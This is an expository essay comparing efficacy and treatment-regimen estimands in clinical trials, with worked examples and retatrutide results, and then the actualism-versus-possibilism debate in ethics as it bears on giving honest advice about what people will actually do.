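All of these methods are harder to apply when the advice changes how willing people are to follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suspected that including this effect would make complex problems with many stages impossible to solve. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) reduces the effect to one number for each patient, called engagement, which determines how likely the patient is to follow a health app's daily recommendation. Demanding recommendations can lower engagement, and following them can either tire patients or build their confidence. The exercise that would help most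 today may therefore be the wrong one to recommend if it makes the patient less likely to exercise next week. The app has to learn how each patient responds over time, so its first recommendations to a new patient are based on a guess.

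## How clinical trials measure both values

In most drug trials, some patients miss doses, stop the treatment or add another one. The same trial can therefore estimate both the drug's effect if people keep taking it and its effect if people behave as the participants did. Medicine regulators in Europe, the United States, China and several other places now require companies to specify a trial's *estimand*, the exact quantity it will estimate, according to *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024). A company has to decide how its estimate will handle patients who depart from the treatment, and so choose between measuring intended value and realistic value.

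### Counting everyone or only those who complied

An *intention-to-treat* analysis keeps every patient in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they took the treatment. A *per-protocol* analysis leaves out patients who departed from the trial's instructions, and it usually gives a biased estimate of what the treatment does when people follow it.

Suppose researchers offer a drug to a random half of the patients in a trial. Of the patients with the offer, 60% take the drug and 40% never start. Nobody in the other half can get it. These are invented average improvements on a 100-point health scale:

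| | Patients who would accept the drug (60%) | Patients who would refuse it (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with the offer | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| Group without the offer | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The drug adds 5 points for the patients who take it. Even without it, those patients would improve by 6 points, while the patients who refuse it improve by 1, perhaps because the patients who take the drug also eat better and keep their appointments.

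The intention-to-treat result is $7 - 4 = 3$ points. This comparison is fair because random assignment gave both groups the same mix of patients, but it measures the effect of *offering* the drug. A per-protocol analysis drops the 40% who never started and keeps everyone in the other group, since they all did as the researchers asked. This gives $11 - 4 = 7$ points, which is 2 more than the drug achieves. The researchers can't fix this by dropping refusers from the other group too, because nobody there was offered the drug, so they can't tell who would have refused it.

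If the second group gets a placebo, patients in both groups can stop treatment. Excluding them from the analysis usually leaves groups that are no longer comparable, because different kinds of people stop in each. Patients on the drug may stop because it makes them sick, and patients on the placebo may stop because they notice no effect.

Leaving patients out of the analysis is sometimes harmless. Kahan and colleagues describe FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways of deciding how much fluid to give patients during emergency bowel surgery. Some patients have their operation cancelled after the researchers have assigned them to a method, because they become too ill or no longer need it. Neither method can affect these patients, so including them pulls the measured difference between the methods towards zero. The method should have no influence on whose operation goes ahead, so comparing only the patients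 who had surgery is fair and more informative.

### The effect on those who took the drug

Researchers who know only the intention-to-treat result and the share of patients who took the drug can still work out the 5 points. The *compliers* are the patients who take the drug if they get the offer and don't take it otherwise. Here they are 60% of each group. If the offer did nothing for the other 40%, the whole 3-point difference came from the compliers:

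$$3 = 0.6 \times c + 0.4 \times 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{3}{0.6} = 5$$

In general, with $Y$ for the outcome, $Z = 1$ for patients with the offer and $D = 1$ for patients who take the drug,

$$\text{effect among compliers} = \frac{\mathrm{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathrm{E}[Y \mid Z=0]}{P(D=1 \mid Z=1) - P(D=1 \mid Z=0)}$$

Economists call the offer an *instrumental variable*, because it changes who takes the drug and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

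- Chance alone decides who gets the offer.
- The offer affects health only by getting people to take the drug.
- One patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's health.
- Nobody does the opposite of what the researchers assign. This holds automatically here, since patients without the offer had no way to get the drug.

The second assumption is the most likely to fail. If the offer includes a long talk with a nurse that improves everyone's health by 1 point, the drug accounts for only 2 of the 3 points, and its effect among compliers is 3.3 points.

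Even when every assumption holds, 5 points is not the effect the drug would have if everyone took it. The trial contains no information about what the drug would do for the 40% who refused. If its effect on them would be $n$ points, the average effect with full compliance is

$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times n = 3 + 0.4n$$

The intended value of putting everyone on the drug is 5 if the refusers would benefit as much as the compliers, and 3 if they would not benefit at all. If they refused because similar drugs had made them ill, and this one would set them back by 5 points, the value is 1. It could therefore be well above or below what the compliers' results suggest.

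### Choosing the question before the trial

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) is the European text of an international guideline on how to specify an estimand. Its central term is *intercurrent event*, which means something that happens after treatment begins and affects how to interpret a patient's measurements or whether they exist, such as stopping the treatment, taking an additional drug or dying. The addendum treats dropping out of the study as a missing-data problem instead, which statisticians address once everyone has agreed on the question the trial should answer.

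For each kind of intercurrent event, the researchers choose a strategy. Under the *treatment-policy* strategy, they use the patient's outcome whether or not the event happened, so stopping early counts as part of the treatment. This gives the realistic value of the treatment under the conditions of the trial. Under a *hypothetical* strategy, they ask what the outcome would have been if the event hadn't happened. If the event is stopping treatment, the answer is close to the intended value.

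The researchers have to describe the scenario, because it can come about in more than one way. The European Medicines Agency gives the example "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that no such medication is available or that the patient is well enough not to need it. A patient would probably do much better in the second case.

There are three other strategies. A *composite* strategy makes the event part of the outcome, for instance by counting anyone who stops because of side effects as a treatment failure. A *while-on-treatment* strategy uses only the measurements from before the event. A *principal-stratum* strategy is limited to a particular kind of patient, such as those who would tolerate the drug if they took it. Researchers can't identify those patients just from who stopped, because nobody knows which patients on the placebo would have tolerated the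 drug.

Researchers can use different strategies for different events in the same trial. Lilly's *What is the impact of retatrutide in patients with obesity or overweight* describes a "hybrid" estimand for knee pain. It uses a hypothetical strategy when patients have knee surgery, start a prohibited weight-loss treatment or take too many painkillers, and the treatment-policy strategy for all other events. Without the hypothetical strategy, pain relief from surgery would be counted as an effect of the drug.

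This vocabulary is cumbersome, but the older terms were misleading. Kahan and colleagues describe a trial of the asthma drug dupilumab that reported an intention-to-treat analysis. Once a patient stopped the drug or took emergency treatment, the researchers treated that patient's later results as missing, and their statistical model in effect filled in what would have happened if the patient had carried on. Most readers would assume that an intention-to-treat analysis counted those later results, and only those who understood the model could have known that the trial's headline figure was hypothetical.

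### Two figures for the same drug

Retatrutide is a weekly injection that the drug company Lilly is testing for obesity and diabetes. For several trials, Lilly publishes two figures for the drug's effect. The *efficacy estimand* is the effect if every participant had stayed on the treatment without adding prohibited drugs. The *treatment-regimen estimand* is the average effect regardless of whether participants stopped the treatment or added prohibited drugs.

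In TRANSCEND-T2D-1, Lilly randomly assigned 537 adults with type 2 diabetes to one of three doses or a placebo for 40 weeks. Lilly (2026) announced the results in March. TRIUMPH-1 lasted 80 weeks and had 2,339 participants with obesity or overweight but without diabetes, and Lilly (2026) announced its results in May. The last column of this table gives the share who stopped because of *adverse events*, which are health problems during the trial, whether or not the drug caused them:

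| | Weight loss, efficacy | Weight loss, treatment-regimen | Difference | Stopped because of adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TRANSCEND-T2D-1** | | | | |
| 4 mg | 11.5% | 11.5% | 0.0 | 2.2% |
| 9 mg | 15.5% | 13.9% | 1.6 | 4.5% |
| 12 mg | 16.8% | 15.3% | 1.5 | 5.1% |
| Placebo | 2.5% | 2.6% | −0.1 | 0.0% |
| **TRIUMPH-1** | | | | |
| 4 mg | 19.0% | 17.6% | 1.4 | 4.1% |
| 9 mg | 25.9% | 23.7% | 2.2 | 6.9% |
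| 12 mg | 28.3% | 25.0% | 3.3 | 11.3% |
| Placebo | 2.2% | 3.9% | −1.7 | 4.9% |

The execution loss is the efficacy result minus the treatment-regimen result. In TRIUMPH-1 it is negative for the placebo group, probably because some participants who saw no results started another weight-loss treatment. The drug's advantage over the placebo therefore falls by more than the drug's own execution loss. The 12 mg dose beats the placebo by 26.1 points under the efficacy estimand and by 21.1 under the treatment-regimen estimand.

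The doses rank in the same order for weight loss under both estimands. But in TRIUMPH-1, the 12 mg dose's lead over the 9 mg dose shrinks from 2.4 percentage points when the plan is followed as intended to 1.3 as people actually carried it out, because departures from the plan reduce weight loss more at the higher dose. If those reductions were about 2.2 times as large at both doses in ordinary care, both doses would produce about 21% weight loss.

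For blood sugar, two doses do change places. The main outcome in TRANSCEND-T2D-1 was the fall in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months. The full results are in Lilly's *What are the results of monotherapy retatrutide*:

| Fall in HbA1c, percentage points | 9 mg | 12 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy estimand | 2.01 | 1.93 |
| Treatment-regimen estimand | 1.86 | 1.94 |

This fits the definition of a ranking reversal but is weak evidence of a real one. Both gaps are 0.08 points, while the standard error of the difference, roughly the error to expect from chance, is about 0.09 for the first row and 0.13 for the second. The two doses also change places on fasting blood sugar, but in the opposite direction, with 12 mg slightly ahead under the efficacy estimand. With three doses and more than a dozen outcomes, a few such swaps are likely even if the doses are equally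 good. A doctor choosing between 9 and 12 mg for blood sugar has no good reason to prefer one over the other on either measure.

Execution losses were much larger in TRIUMPH-4, a trial of 445 people with knee arthritis and obesity or overweight. Lilly (2025) reported weight loss of 26.4% at 9 mg and 28.7% at 12 mg under the efficacy estimand, but 20.0% and 23.7% under the treatment-regimen estimand. The execution loss was larger at the lower dose (6.4 points against 5.0), even though fewer people on that dose stopped because of adverse events (12.2% against 18.2%). The share who stop for medical reasons is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss. People also stop for other reasons, and someone who stops after a month loses more of the benefit than someone who stops after a year.

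Some participants stopped because they thought they were losing too much weight. If value is measured only by weight lost, their stopping adds to the execution loss, but they may have been right to stop. A better measure would not count weight loss beyond a certain point as a benefit.

### What the drug "really" does

People who prefer the efficacy figure can argue that it shows what the drug does, while the other figure mixes the drug's effect with the habits of the trial's participants. This argument has some merit. A chemist comparing two molecules doesn't want the answer to depend on which trial had more forgetful participants, and someone who is sure to take every dose has little use for an average that includes people who stopped taking the drug.

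Patients who stopped because they couldn't tolerate the drug are a problem for the efficacy estimand, which requires a scenario in which they either didn't have the side effects or carried on despite them. The European Medicines Agency considers such scenarios to be of limited interest, and points out that being unable to tolerate a treatment may itself be evidence that a patient can't do well on it. If a drug makes one patient in ten too sick to continue, an estimate that assumes they didn't get sick leaves out one of the drug's effects.

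A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In TRIUMPH-1, 11.3% of participants on 12 mg stopped because of adverse events. Suppose that none of them could have continued and that they lost 10% of their weight on average (an invented figure), while everyone else would have lost 28.3% by staying on the drug. The best average this group could have achieved is then

$$0.887 \times 28.3 + 0.113 \times 10 \approx 26.2$$

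This figure is 2.1 points below the efficacy figure and 1.2 points above the treatment-regimen figure. Only the 1.2 points were lost in execution and could have been prevented by better support for patients. The other 2.1 points come from comparing the drug with a hypothetical version that everyone can tolerate.

The efficacy figure also depends partly on predictions. Researchers have to estimate how patients who stopped taking the drug would have fared if they had continued, usually from patients with similar earlier results who stayed on it. If people tend to stop when the drug is about to work less well for them, the estimate will be too optimistic. The figure doesn't describe perfect use of the full dose either, because Lilly's definition allows for interruptions and dose changes. Some participants whose results contributed to the 28.3% figure may have spent part of the trial on less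 than 12 mg.

The efficacy estimand is easily mistaken for a per-protocol analysis. Fierce Biotech's *Lilly's triple-G bet lowers blood sugar, prompts 16.8% weight loss* describes it as "only assessing patients who received treatment as intended". Lilly's 2025 announcement defined the figure as efficacy in all randomised participants "who remained on" the treatment, whereas its 2026 announcements define it as what efficacy would have been if they had all remained on it. The later definition is correct for a hypothetical strategy. Under the earlier wording, people who stayed on the drug would be compared with people who stayed on the placebo, and those groups may differ in more than their treatment.

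TRIUMPH-3, a trial in people with severe obesity and heart disease, shows how much a result can change when researchers leave out events that happen after people stop treatment. Lilly (2026) reported heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. When the researchers counted all of these events during the study's treatment period, the rate was 12% higher on retatrutide than on placebo. When they left out events more than 35 days after a participant stopped treatment, it was 8% lower. Neither figure is evidence of harm or benefit, because the confidence intervals run from roughly half the placebo rate to nearly double it. But the second analysis, which Lilly had not planned in advance, is less trustworthy. People may stop taking a drug because their health is getting worse, and a heart attack two months later would then not be counted.

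The weakness of the treatment-regimen figure, by contrast, is that it reflects how people behave in a trial. Kahan and colleagues note that a treatment-policy estimate matches routine practice only if the same intercurrent events happen in both. Participants in TRIUMPH-4, for example, received individual counselling on diet and exercise, which many ordinary patients would not get. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial can become less relevant to routine practice if it includes measures to prevent events that would normally occur there.

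Adherence in ordinary care could also be better than in the trial. Trial participants don't know whether they are on the drug or the placebo, and those who suspect they are on the placebo have little reason to continue. A doctor in a clinic can also adjust the dose more freely. For an expensive injection that often causes nausea, lower adherence in ordinary care seems the safer guess, but the trial can't confirm it. A health service should correct the treatment-regimen figure for its own patients, as it would any estimate from another setting.

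### Telling a bad plan from bad execution

Suppose two hospitals each test a programme to prevent falls, by offering it to a random half of their patients. Both trials find no difference between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 fewer falls per hundred patients to 0.8 more. In the first hospital 95% of the patients with the offer completed the programme, and in the second only 20% did. Dividing by these shares gives the effect among the patients who completed it:

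| | Completed the programme | Effect of the offer | Effect among those who completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 95% | −0.8 to 0.8 | −0.84 to 0.84 |
| Second hospital | 20% | −0.8 to 0.8 | −4 to 4 |

The first programme is bad, or at least weak, since almost everyone completed it and it made little difference. The second might prevent or cause four falls per hundred patients who complete it. Nobody can tell these two situations apart without a record of *fidelity*, which is how closely people followed the plan. Without one, both hospitals would probably drop their programmes, and the second hospital might be dropping a good one.

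Researchers need to record how much of the plan each person carried out. If many of the second hospital's patients benefited from doing half of the programme, the offer affected people who don't count as having completed it, so dividing by 20% gives the wrong answer. The researchers could count anyone who did any part of the programme as having taken it up, but the result would then be an average over full and partial versions.

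It also needs to give the reasons for departures, because the plan itself causes some execution failures. The European Medicines Agency recommends collecting these reasons, and notes that "loss to follow-up" may mean that a patient stopped because the treatment wasn't working. If patients drop out of the falls programme because its exercises hurt, the remedy is to change the exercises, but if they drop out because the physiotherapist is always double-booked, the hospital can keep the plan and hire another physiotherapist.

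Using the record to compare people who followed the plan closely with people who didn't has the same flaw as a per-protocol analysis, and can be worse. In the invented drug trial, patients who took the drug improved by 11 points and patients who refused it improved by 1, so this comparison would put the drug's effect at 10 points, twice the true one. To learn whether better execution would help, a hospital should randomly give some wards extra support in carrying out the programme, then check whether both fidelity and results improve.

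### Which figure regulators and patients need

The guideline doesn't favour either value. The European Medicines Agency accepts that randomisation is fundamental to a good trial but questions whether an intention-to-treat effect is always the one most relevant to a decision. When the alternatives can't be estimated reliably, it considers treatment-policy estimates more generally acceptable to regulators because they need fewer assumptions, but recommends also presenting the other estimates with their limitations.

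Some hypothetical questions are clearly useful to a regulator. Denying emergency treatment to participants on a placebo would be unethical, so a trial of an asthma drug may end up comparing the drug with a placebo plus more emergency treatment. A regulator who wants to know whether the drug works at all may reasonably ask what would have happened if the emergency treatment had not been available. Another question is what would have happened if patients who couldn't tolerate the drug had been able to. That would require a change in their bodies rather than in what doctors can prescribe, and it is much harder to say what the answer would be useful for.

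When a trial aims to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, the treatment-policy strategy can also make the new drug look better than it is. Suppose the old drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and the new one by 6, and the regulator will accept a new drug that is up to 3 points worse. If half the patients in each group switch to a third drug that lowers it by 8, the averages become 9 and 7. The new drug passes because the measured gap is 2 points, although the drug itself is 4 points worse. The European Medicines Agency warns of this and suggests choosing an estimand that deals with switching directly.

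Companies have a reason to prefer the larger figure. Lilly's headlines gave 16.8% for TRANSCEND-T2D-1 and 28.3% for TRIUMPH-1, though both announcements also included the treatment-regimen results. Its July announcement of TRIUMPH-2 and TRIUMPH-3 gave weight loss only under the efficacy estimand. Some journalists use the treatment-regimen figure instead. Bloomberg's *Lilly’s Experimental Diabetes Shot Yields Record Weight Loss* (2026) led with 15.3% and explained that this measure includes people who stopped treatment. When the *New England Journal of Medicine* published TRIUMPH-1 in September, Mogensen, in *Blockbuster retatrutide trial signals a ‘new high-water mark’ for weight-loss drugs*, reported a loss of up to 25%. A reader who had seen only Lilly's May headline might have mistaken the change of measure for a weaker result.

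The treatment-regimen figure is the better starting point for a health service deciding whether to pay for the drug, because the service will also pay for people who later stop. A patient deciding whether to try the drug needs to know how much weight they can expect to lose if they tolerate it, which is a principal-stratum question. Neither figure gives this, because the 25.0% average includes people who gave up and the 28.3% includes guesses about people who couldn't have continued. One way to estimate it is to give everyone the drug for a few weeks, then randomise only those who tolerate it. The patient would also want to know how likely they are to tolerate the drug, and the European Medicines Agency recommends publishing the proportion of people who do alongside the result.

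## Which answer an adviser should give

The published figures for pills and injections describe groups of people. A forecast of how one person will carry out a plan is different if that person hears it, because they can prove it wrong. A patient whose doctor says "you will probably stop taking this" can decide to keep taking it. Philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether what people ought to do depends on what they would go on to do, and their standard example is a professor who procrastinates.

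### Professor Procrastinate

The example comes from a 1978 paper by Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student is about to present a paper as a job talk, and Professor Procrastinate gets a request to review it. If she agrees and writes the review, the student receives a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and doesn't write the review, the student gets no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if she agreed to, she would not do it.

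*Possibilism* is the view that people ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to them over the rest of their lives. On this view Procrastinate ought to accept, because her best course is to accept and then write the review. *Actualism* is the view that people ought to do whatever would turn out best given how they would behave afterwards, so Procrastinate ought to decline. Both sides can agree that she could write the review but wouldn't. They disagree about whether the fact that she wouldn't write it affects what she ought to do now.

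In effect, possibilism judges accepting by its intended value, and actualism by its realistic value. Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining 4, and accepting without writing it 0. If $p$ is the probability that Procrastinate would write the review after accepting, the expected value of accepting is $10p$, which is more than 4 only if $p$ is above 0.4. If $p$ is 0.3, accepting has a realistic value of 3 and an execution loss of 7. Declining has no execution loss, because it leaves her nothing to follow through on.

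Philosophers usually simplify by treating it as certain that she wouldn't write, but this makes no important difference. In *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, Timmerman and Swenson (2019) invite readers to replace the certainty with a high probability, and in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore states actualism in terms of a probability distribution over the ways things could turn out. A possibilist would tell Procrastinate to accept even if $p$ were 1%, as long as she was able to write the review.

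In general, if the best outcome is worth $b$, declining $d$ and the worst outcome $w$, accepting has the higher expected value when

$$p > \frac{d - w}{b - w}$$

Cohen and Timmerman give an example with a much higher threshold in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. Alice is invited to her ex-partner's wedding. Going and staying sober is worth 20, declining and working on a paper is worth 15, and going and getting drunk is worth −20. Although going and staying sober is the best thing she could do, she should accept only if she is at least 87.5% sure she would stay sober.

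### The case against each view

Following possibilism can lead to the worst outcome. In a harsher version of the Procrastinate case, if Procrastinate accepts but doesn't write, the student gets no job offer and commits suicide. According to possibilism, Procrastinate still ought to accept, because she could accept and write. If the outcome in which the student dies is worth −50, accepting has a higher expected value than declining only when she is more than 90% likely to follow through.

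Possibilists answer by distinguishing unconditional from *conditional obligations*. Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review, and therefore to accept. She also has a conditional obligation to decline if she isn't going to write it. Kiesewetter (2018), in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, separates two ways of reading such an obligation, with an example from the philosopher John Broome. A worker ought to see a doctor and has to take a day off to do it, but would spend the day at home feeling anxious instead. The conditional obligation could be either of these:

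- **Narrow scope:** if the worker won't see the doctor, the worker ought not to take the day off.
- **Wide scope:** the worker ought to make sure that, if they won't see the doctor, they don't take the day off.

Since the worker won't see the doctor, the narrow version implies that the worker ought not to take the day off, as actualists conclude. The wide version doesn't imply this, because the worker can also comply with it by taking the day off and seeing the doctor. Kiesewetter, a possibilist, accepts only the wide version.

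White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, criticised an earlier defence of this position on the grounds that the wide obligation follows trivially from the obligation to see the doctor. It would therefore hold even if a wasted day off did no harm, so it can't explain why the harm matters. Kiesewetter's most useful reply is that the harm explains how *important* the obligation is, even if it doesn't explain why the obligation exists. In Procrastinate's case, declining falls 6 points short of the best outcome and accepting without writing falls 10 short, so it is more important to avoid the second failure. This answers White, but it is little help to Procrastinate, who still has an unconditional obligation to accept.

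Possibilism is also hard to believe when only the person's own interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard's example is Smith, who is afraid of flying and wouldn't board the plane even with a ticket. It seems obvious that Smith should save the money. Michael Zimmerman replies that possibilism treats this case like any other, since boarding is under Smith's control. That is consistent, but it means Smith ought to buy the ticket. Baker's *Knowing Yourself* points out that someone who often overeats shouldn't keep junk food in the house, even if keeping it and resisting it would be better still.

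The main objection to actualism is that it seems to excuse people because of their own faults. Timmerman and Swenson describe Gabi, who has $500 and knows that if she keeps it until tomorrow, she will spend it on a tablet instead of using it to save three lives. She therefore buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. Actualism implies that her selfishness gets her out of an obligation, because buying the tablet today is permissible even though buying it tomorrow would be wrong.

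Possibilism has a similar weakness. Apathetic Andy can give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Both courses are equally good, so possibilism permits the video games. But Andy will give the money only if he reads Singer first, so actualism requires him to read Singer.

Another of Baker's examples, adapted from the philosopher Jennie Louise, helps to show the limits of the objection about excuses. Sarah can save everyone in a power plant by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it, and she would choose to let go and run. If she presses an alarm instead, half the workers will survive. Baker argues that Sarah can't justify letting half of them die by saying that she would otherwise have let them all die. That seems right as a judgement of Sarah. But a colleague who knows her well and is advising her by phone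 should tell her to press the alarm, unless the colleague thinks she is more than 50% likely to hold on. The objection is about what Sarah can say in her own defence, so an adviser can accept it and still base the advice on what she is likely to do.

Some forms of actualism also imply conflicting obligations. According to Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Procrastinate ought to decline but also ought to accept and write. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they reply that she can still do everything she ought. If she did accept and write, it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write, and the obligation to decline would disappear. Kiesewetter objects that such obligations are no use to someone trying to decide. If Procrastinate believed she had both, she would have to form two incompatible intentions or fail to intend something she thought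 she ought to do. The early actualism of Smith and of Jordan Howard Sobel avoids the conflict by dropping the obligation to accept and write, but this excuses Procrastinate completely.

Portmore gives the example of Alice, who is about to give her rival Betty a glass of arsenic. If we judge an action only by whether it is better than what Alice would otherwise do, then she ought to give Betty drain cleaner, which would injure Betty but not kill her. This test ignores the fact that Alice could give Betty water instead. Advisers make the same mistake when they recommend something only because it is better than what the person was going to do.

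### What Procrastinate can settle now

In a 1978 paper, Smith revised her earlier actualism by asking what a person controls at the time of the decision. Later philosophers developed the idea into *securitism*, which counts only the courses of action that a person can secure now by forming the right intentions.

Securitism implies different answers for two versions of the Procrastinate case. In the first, Procrastinate would accept already intending not to write, but if she decided now to accept and write, she would do both. Securitism implies that she ought to make that decision, since the only obstacle is an intention she can change immediately. In the second, when next month came she would put off writing whatever she had resolved today. She therefore can't secure accepting and writing, and declining is the best option she has left.

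| | Possibilism | Simple actualism | Securitism |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would write if she resolved to now, but would accept in bad faith | Accept | Decline | Accept |
| She would not write whatever she resolved now | Accept | Decline | Decline |

Cohen and Timmerman (2016) argue in *Actualism Has Control Issues* for drawing the line at what the person can settle now. A sadistic doctor, Suzy, can cure her patient completely with two injections of one drug, or give him half as many years with two injections of another. Any other combination kills him. If she started the complete cure, she would withhold the second injection, so actualism implies that she ought to start the partial cure. But if she could settle both injections now by forming one intention, actualism would be treating the first as up to her and the second as a given, although she has the same control over both. If she can't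 settle the second injection now, the partial cure is the right choice.

The objection about excuses also applies to securitism. Gabi can't ensure today that she will give her money away tomorrow, so securitism permits her to buy the tablet. Its verdicts can change as a person's control changes. If Procrastinate accepts against her friend's advice, she can write the review just by deciding to once the paper arrives, and on all three views she ought to. Her friend can therefore advise her to decline at first and, after she has accepted, advise her to write the review without contradiction.

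An adviser may find it difficult to tell whether Procrastinate would write the review if she resolved to. Baker remarks that his future self often lets him down, whatever he resolves today. If Procrastinate sincerely resolved to write her last five reviews and wrote none of them, another resolution won't help much. But if she has never seriously tried, the adviser can't tell from her record what a serious attempt would achieve.

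Control also comes in degrees. A firm resolution might raise the probability of a review from 10% to 50% without guaranteeing one. Accepting with the resolution is then worth 5 and declining is worth 4, so she should resolve to write and accept. She may also be able to do something now that makes her more likely to follow through. Suppose that promising a colleague a draft by Friday raises the probability to 70%, but the extra pressure lowers the value of accepting by 1 point. Accepting is then worth $10 \times 0.7 - 1 = 6$. An adviser who compares only "accept" and "decline" will miss this option, which is the best realistic one.

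### Whether good advice can be false

Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend whether to accept. The friend knows that Procrastinate almost certainly wouldn't write the review, so it seems the friend should tell her to decline. Actualists have used this as an argument against possibilism, on the grounds that if a good adviser would tell her to decline, then surely she ought to decline.

Possibilists such as Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson reject the last step. They hold that the friend, like Procrastinate, ought to do the best that *the friend* can do. The friend can't get Procrastinate to write the review, but can get her to decline by telling her that she ought to. The friend should therefore give this advice even though it is false. Feldman supports this with the example of a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. Hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, so he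 ought to turn right, but nobody should tell him to.

Feldman's example proves that the best thing to say can be false, so the fact that a friend should *say* "you ought to decline" doesn't show that Procrastinate ought to decline. But the instruction to turn left works only because the child doesn't know the reason for it, whereas Procrastinate's friend can give her all the reasons to decline: she tends not to finish reviews, the student will suffer if she doesn't finish this one, and somebody else is available. The advice persuades her because she understands these reasons.

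*Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), a blog post defending actualism, asks what a well-meaning observer would want to happen. An observer who told the child to turn left would be hoping that he turned right, so what the observer wants differs from what the observer should say. In Procrastinate's case the two match, because anyone who knew her habits would want her to decline and should tell her to. The child's case therefore can't explain away the advice to decline.

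This still doesn't refute possibilism. A possibilist can say that the observer wants her to decline *given that she won't write*, and that this reflects Procrastinate's conditional obligation. The observer most wants her to accept and write. The observer's reaction shows that accepting would be a bad decision in the circumstances, but philosophers can agree on that and still disagree about whether to express it by saying she "ought" to decline.

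An honest friend therefore doesn't have to settle the dispute. The friend can say, "You could write this review, and that would be best. I don't think you will. If I'm right, you should say no." Possibilists and actualists can both accept all three sentences. Advice and obligation seem to differ only when the friend uses a single "ought" to express the ability, the prediction and the recommendation.

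Habgood-Coote's account of advising in *Thinking Together* (2024) helps to explain what honesty requires here. Habgood-Coote argues that advising is a way of thinking through somebody's problem with them. The adviser treats the problem as if it were shared, but keeps to the question the other person asked and leaves the decision to them. The adviser starts from that person's beliefs and preferences, but may argue for changing them. For example, Hannah gives Tariq a marathon training plan, and he decides to follow it. If she then starts phoning him early in the morning to get him out of bed, she has gone beyond advising.

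By this standard, telling the child to turn left is more steering than advice, though saving hundreds of lives is a good enough reason to do it. An ordinary adviser doesn't have that justification. A doctor who privately decides that a patient won't keep up a treatment, and then says that a weaker treatment is "the best one for you", has answered a different question from the one the patient asked. The patient may know something the doctor doesn't, such as that a spouse will be giving the injections, but has no chance to mention it.

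An honest adviser also would not tell Procrastinate that she can't write this review when the adviser only predicts that she won't. That would be false, and it may discourage her from trying. The adviser can instead tell her that she has written three of the last ten reviews, which is true, and she can dispute whether that record applies to this one.

### People who overrate themselves

An adviser can answer in four ways, each of which works badly for some people. The adviser can give only the intended value ("if you accept and write it, the student will get a first-rate offer"), only the realistic value ("if you accept, the student will probably be worse off"), both values, or conditional advice ("accept only if you will write it").

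Suppose that ten professors receive requests like Procrastinate's, each from a different student. Three of them would write the review after accepting and seven would not, but the adviser can't tell which are which. For a professor picked at random, accepting has an intended value of 10 and a realistic value of 3, while declining is worth 4. If the professors follow the advice as they understand it, the ten students get these totals:

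| Advice | What the professors do | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended value only | All ten accept | 30 |
| Realistic value only | All ten decline | 40 |
| Conditional advice | Only the three who would write accept | 58 |
| Conditional advice | Four of the other seven also accept, wrongly expecting to write | 42 |
| Conditional advice | All seven also accept, wrongly expecting to write | 30 |

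Conditional advice works best when people know themselves, because it lets each person use knowledge the adviser lacks. Each professor who wrongly expects to write lowers the total by 4 points, so conditional advice does worse than a blanket "decline" once five of the seven make this mistake. If all seven do, it does no better than giving only the intended value, because nobody thinks the condition excludes them.

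Giving both values, along with the fact that only three in ten professors write the review, may correct some of this overconfidence, but it may also discourage some reliable professors. Each overconfident professor who declines as a result adds 4 points, and each reliable one who declines subtracts 6, so the figures help only if they deter more than one and a half overconfident professors for each reliable one. The adviser should also state the threshold, "It is worth accepting only if you are more than 40% likely to write it." A professor who doesn't think the 30% figure applies to them can then see how much more reliable than average they would have to be.

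People are especially likely to overrate themselves when they choose a demanding commitment. In *Moral Demands and Not Doing the Best One Can*, Louise (2007) describes a choice between giving up almost everything to help the world's poorest people and giving a modest share of one's income. Giving up almost everything looks far better if we assume the person will keep doing it. But a typical person would fail after much guilt and perhaps lasting damage to their relationships, and would end up giving only a modest amount. If they made and kept a modest commitment instead, they would help the poor just as much, with less guilt and less risk to their relationships. Louise points out that people usually describe this choice as if the person will follow through. An adviser can correct this by describing what usually happens to people who make each commitment.

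The best remedy for overconfidence is a condition that people can check without predicting their own behaviour. To follow the advice "Accept only if you will write it", Procrastinate has to predict what she will do. An adviser could instead tell her to accept only if she finished her last two reviews on time, or only if she can set aside Thursday afternoon now. Setting aside the time also makes her more likely to write the review. An adviser talking to one person can ask about her diary, but someone writing one rule for thousands of people can't ask each of them.

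Conditional advice can also sound like permission. Louise discusses an example from Lloyd Humberstone about whether a concentration camp doctor who is going to torture a prisoner ought to give an anaesthetic first. If someone could persuade the doctor to use the anaesthetic, but not to stop, they should. But "if you are going to do this, use an anaesthetic" must not suggest that the torture is acceptable once the prisoner is unconscious. Michael McKinsey's theory of *levels of obligation* provides a way to avoid this. In one illustration, Ben can press no button, which kills nobody, or one of three buttons that kill one, two or three people. If he presses the third, he violates a primary obligation to press none, a secondary obligation to press the first and a tertiary obligation to press the second. An adviser can rank Procrastinate's options in the same way, telling her that writing the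 review is best, declining is second best, and accepting and then forgetting about it is worst.

### When the advice changes what people do

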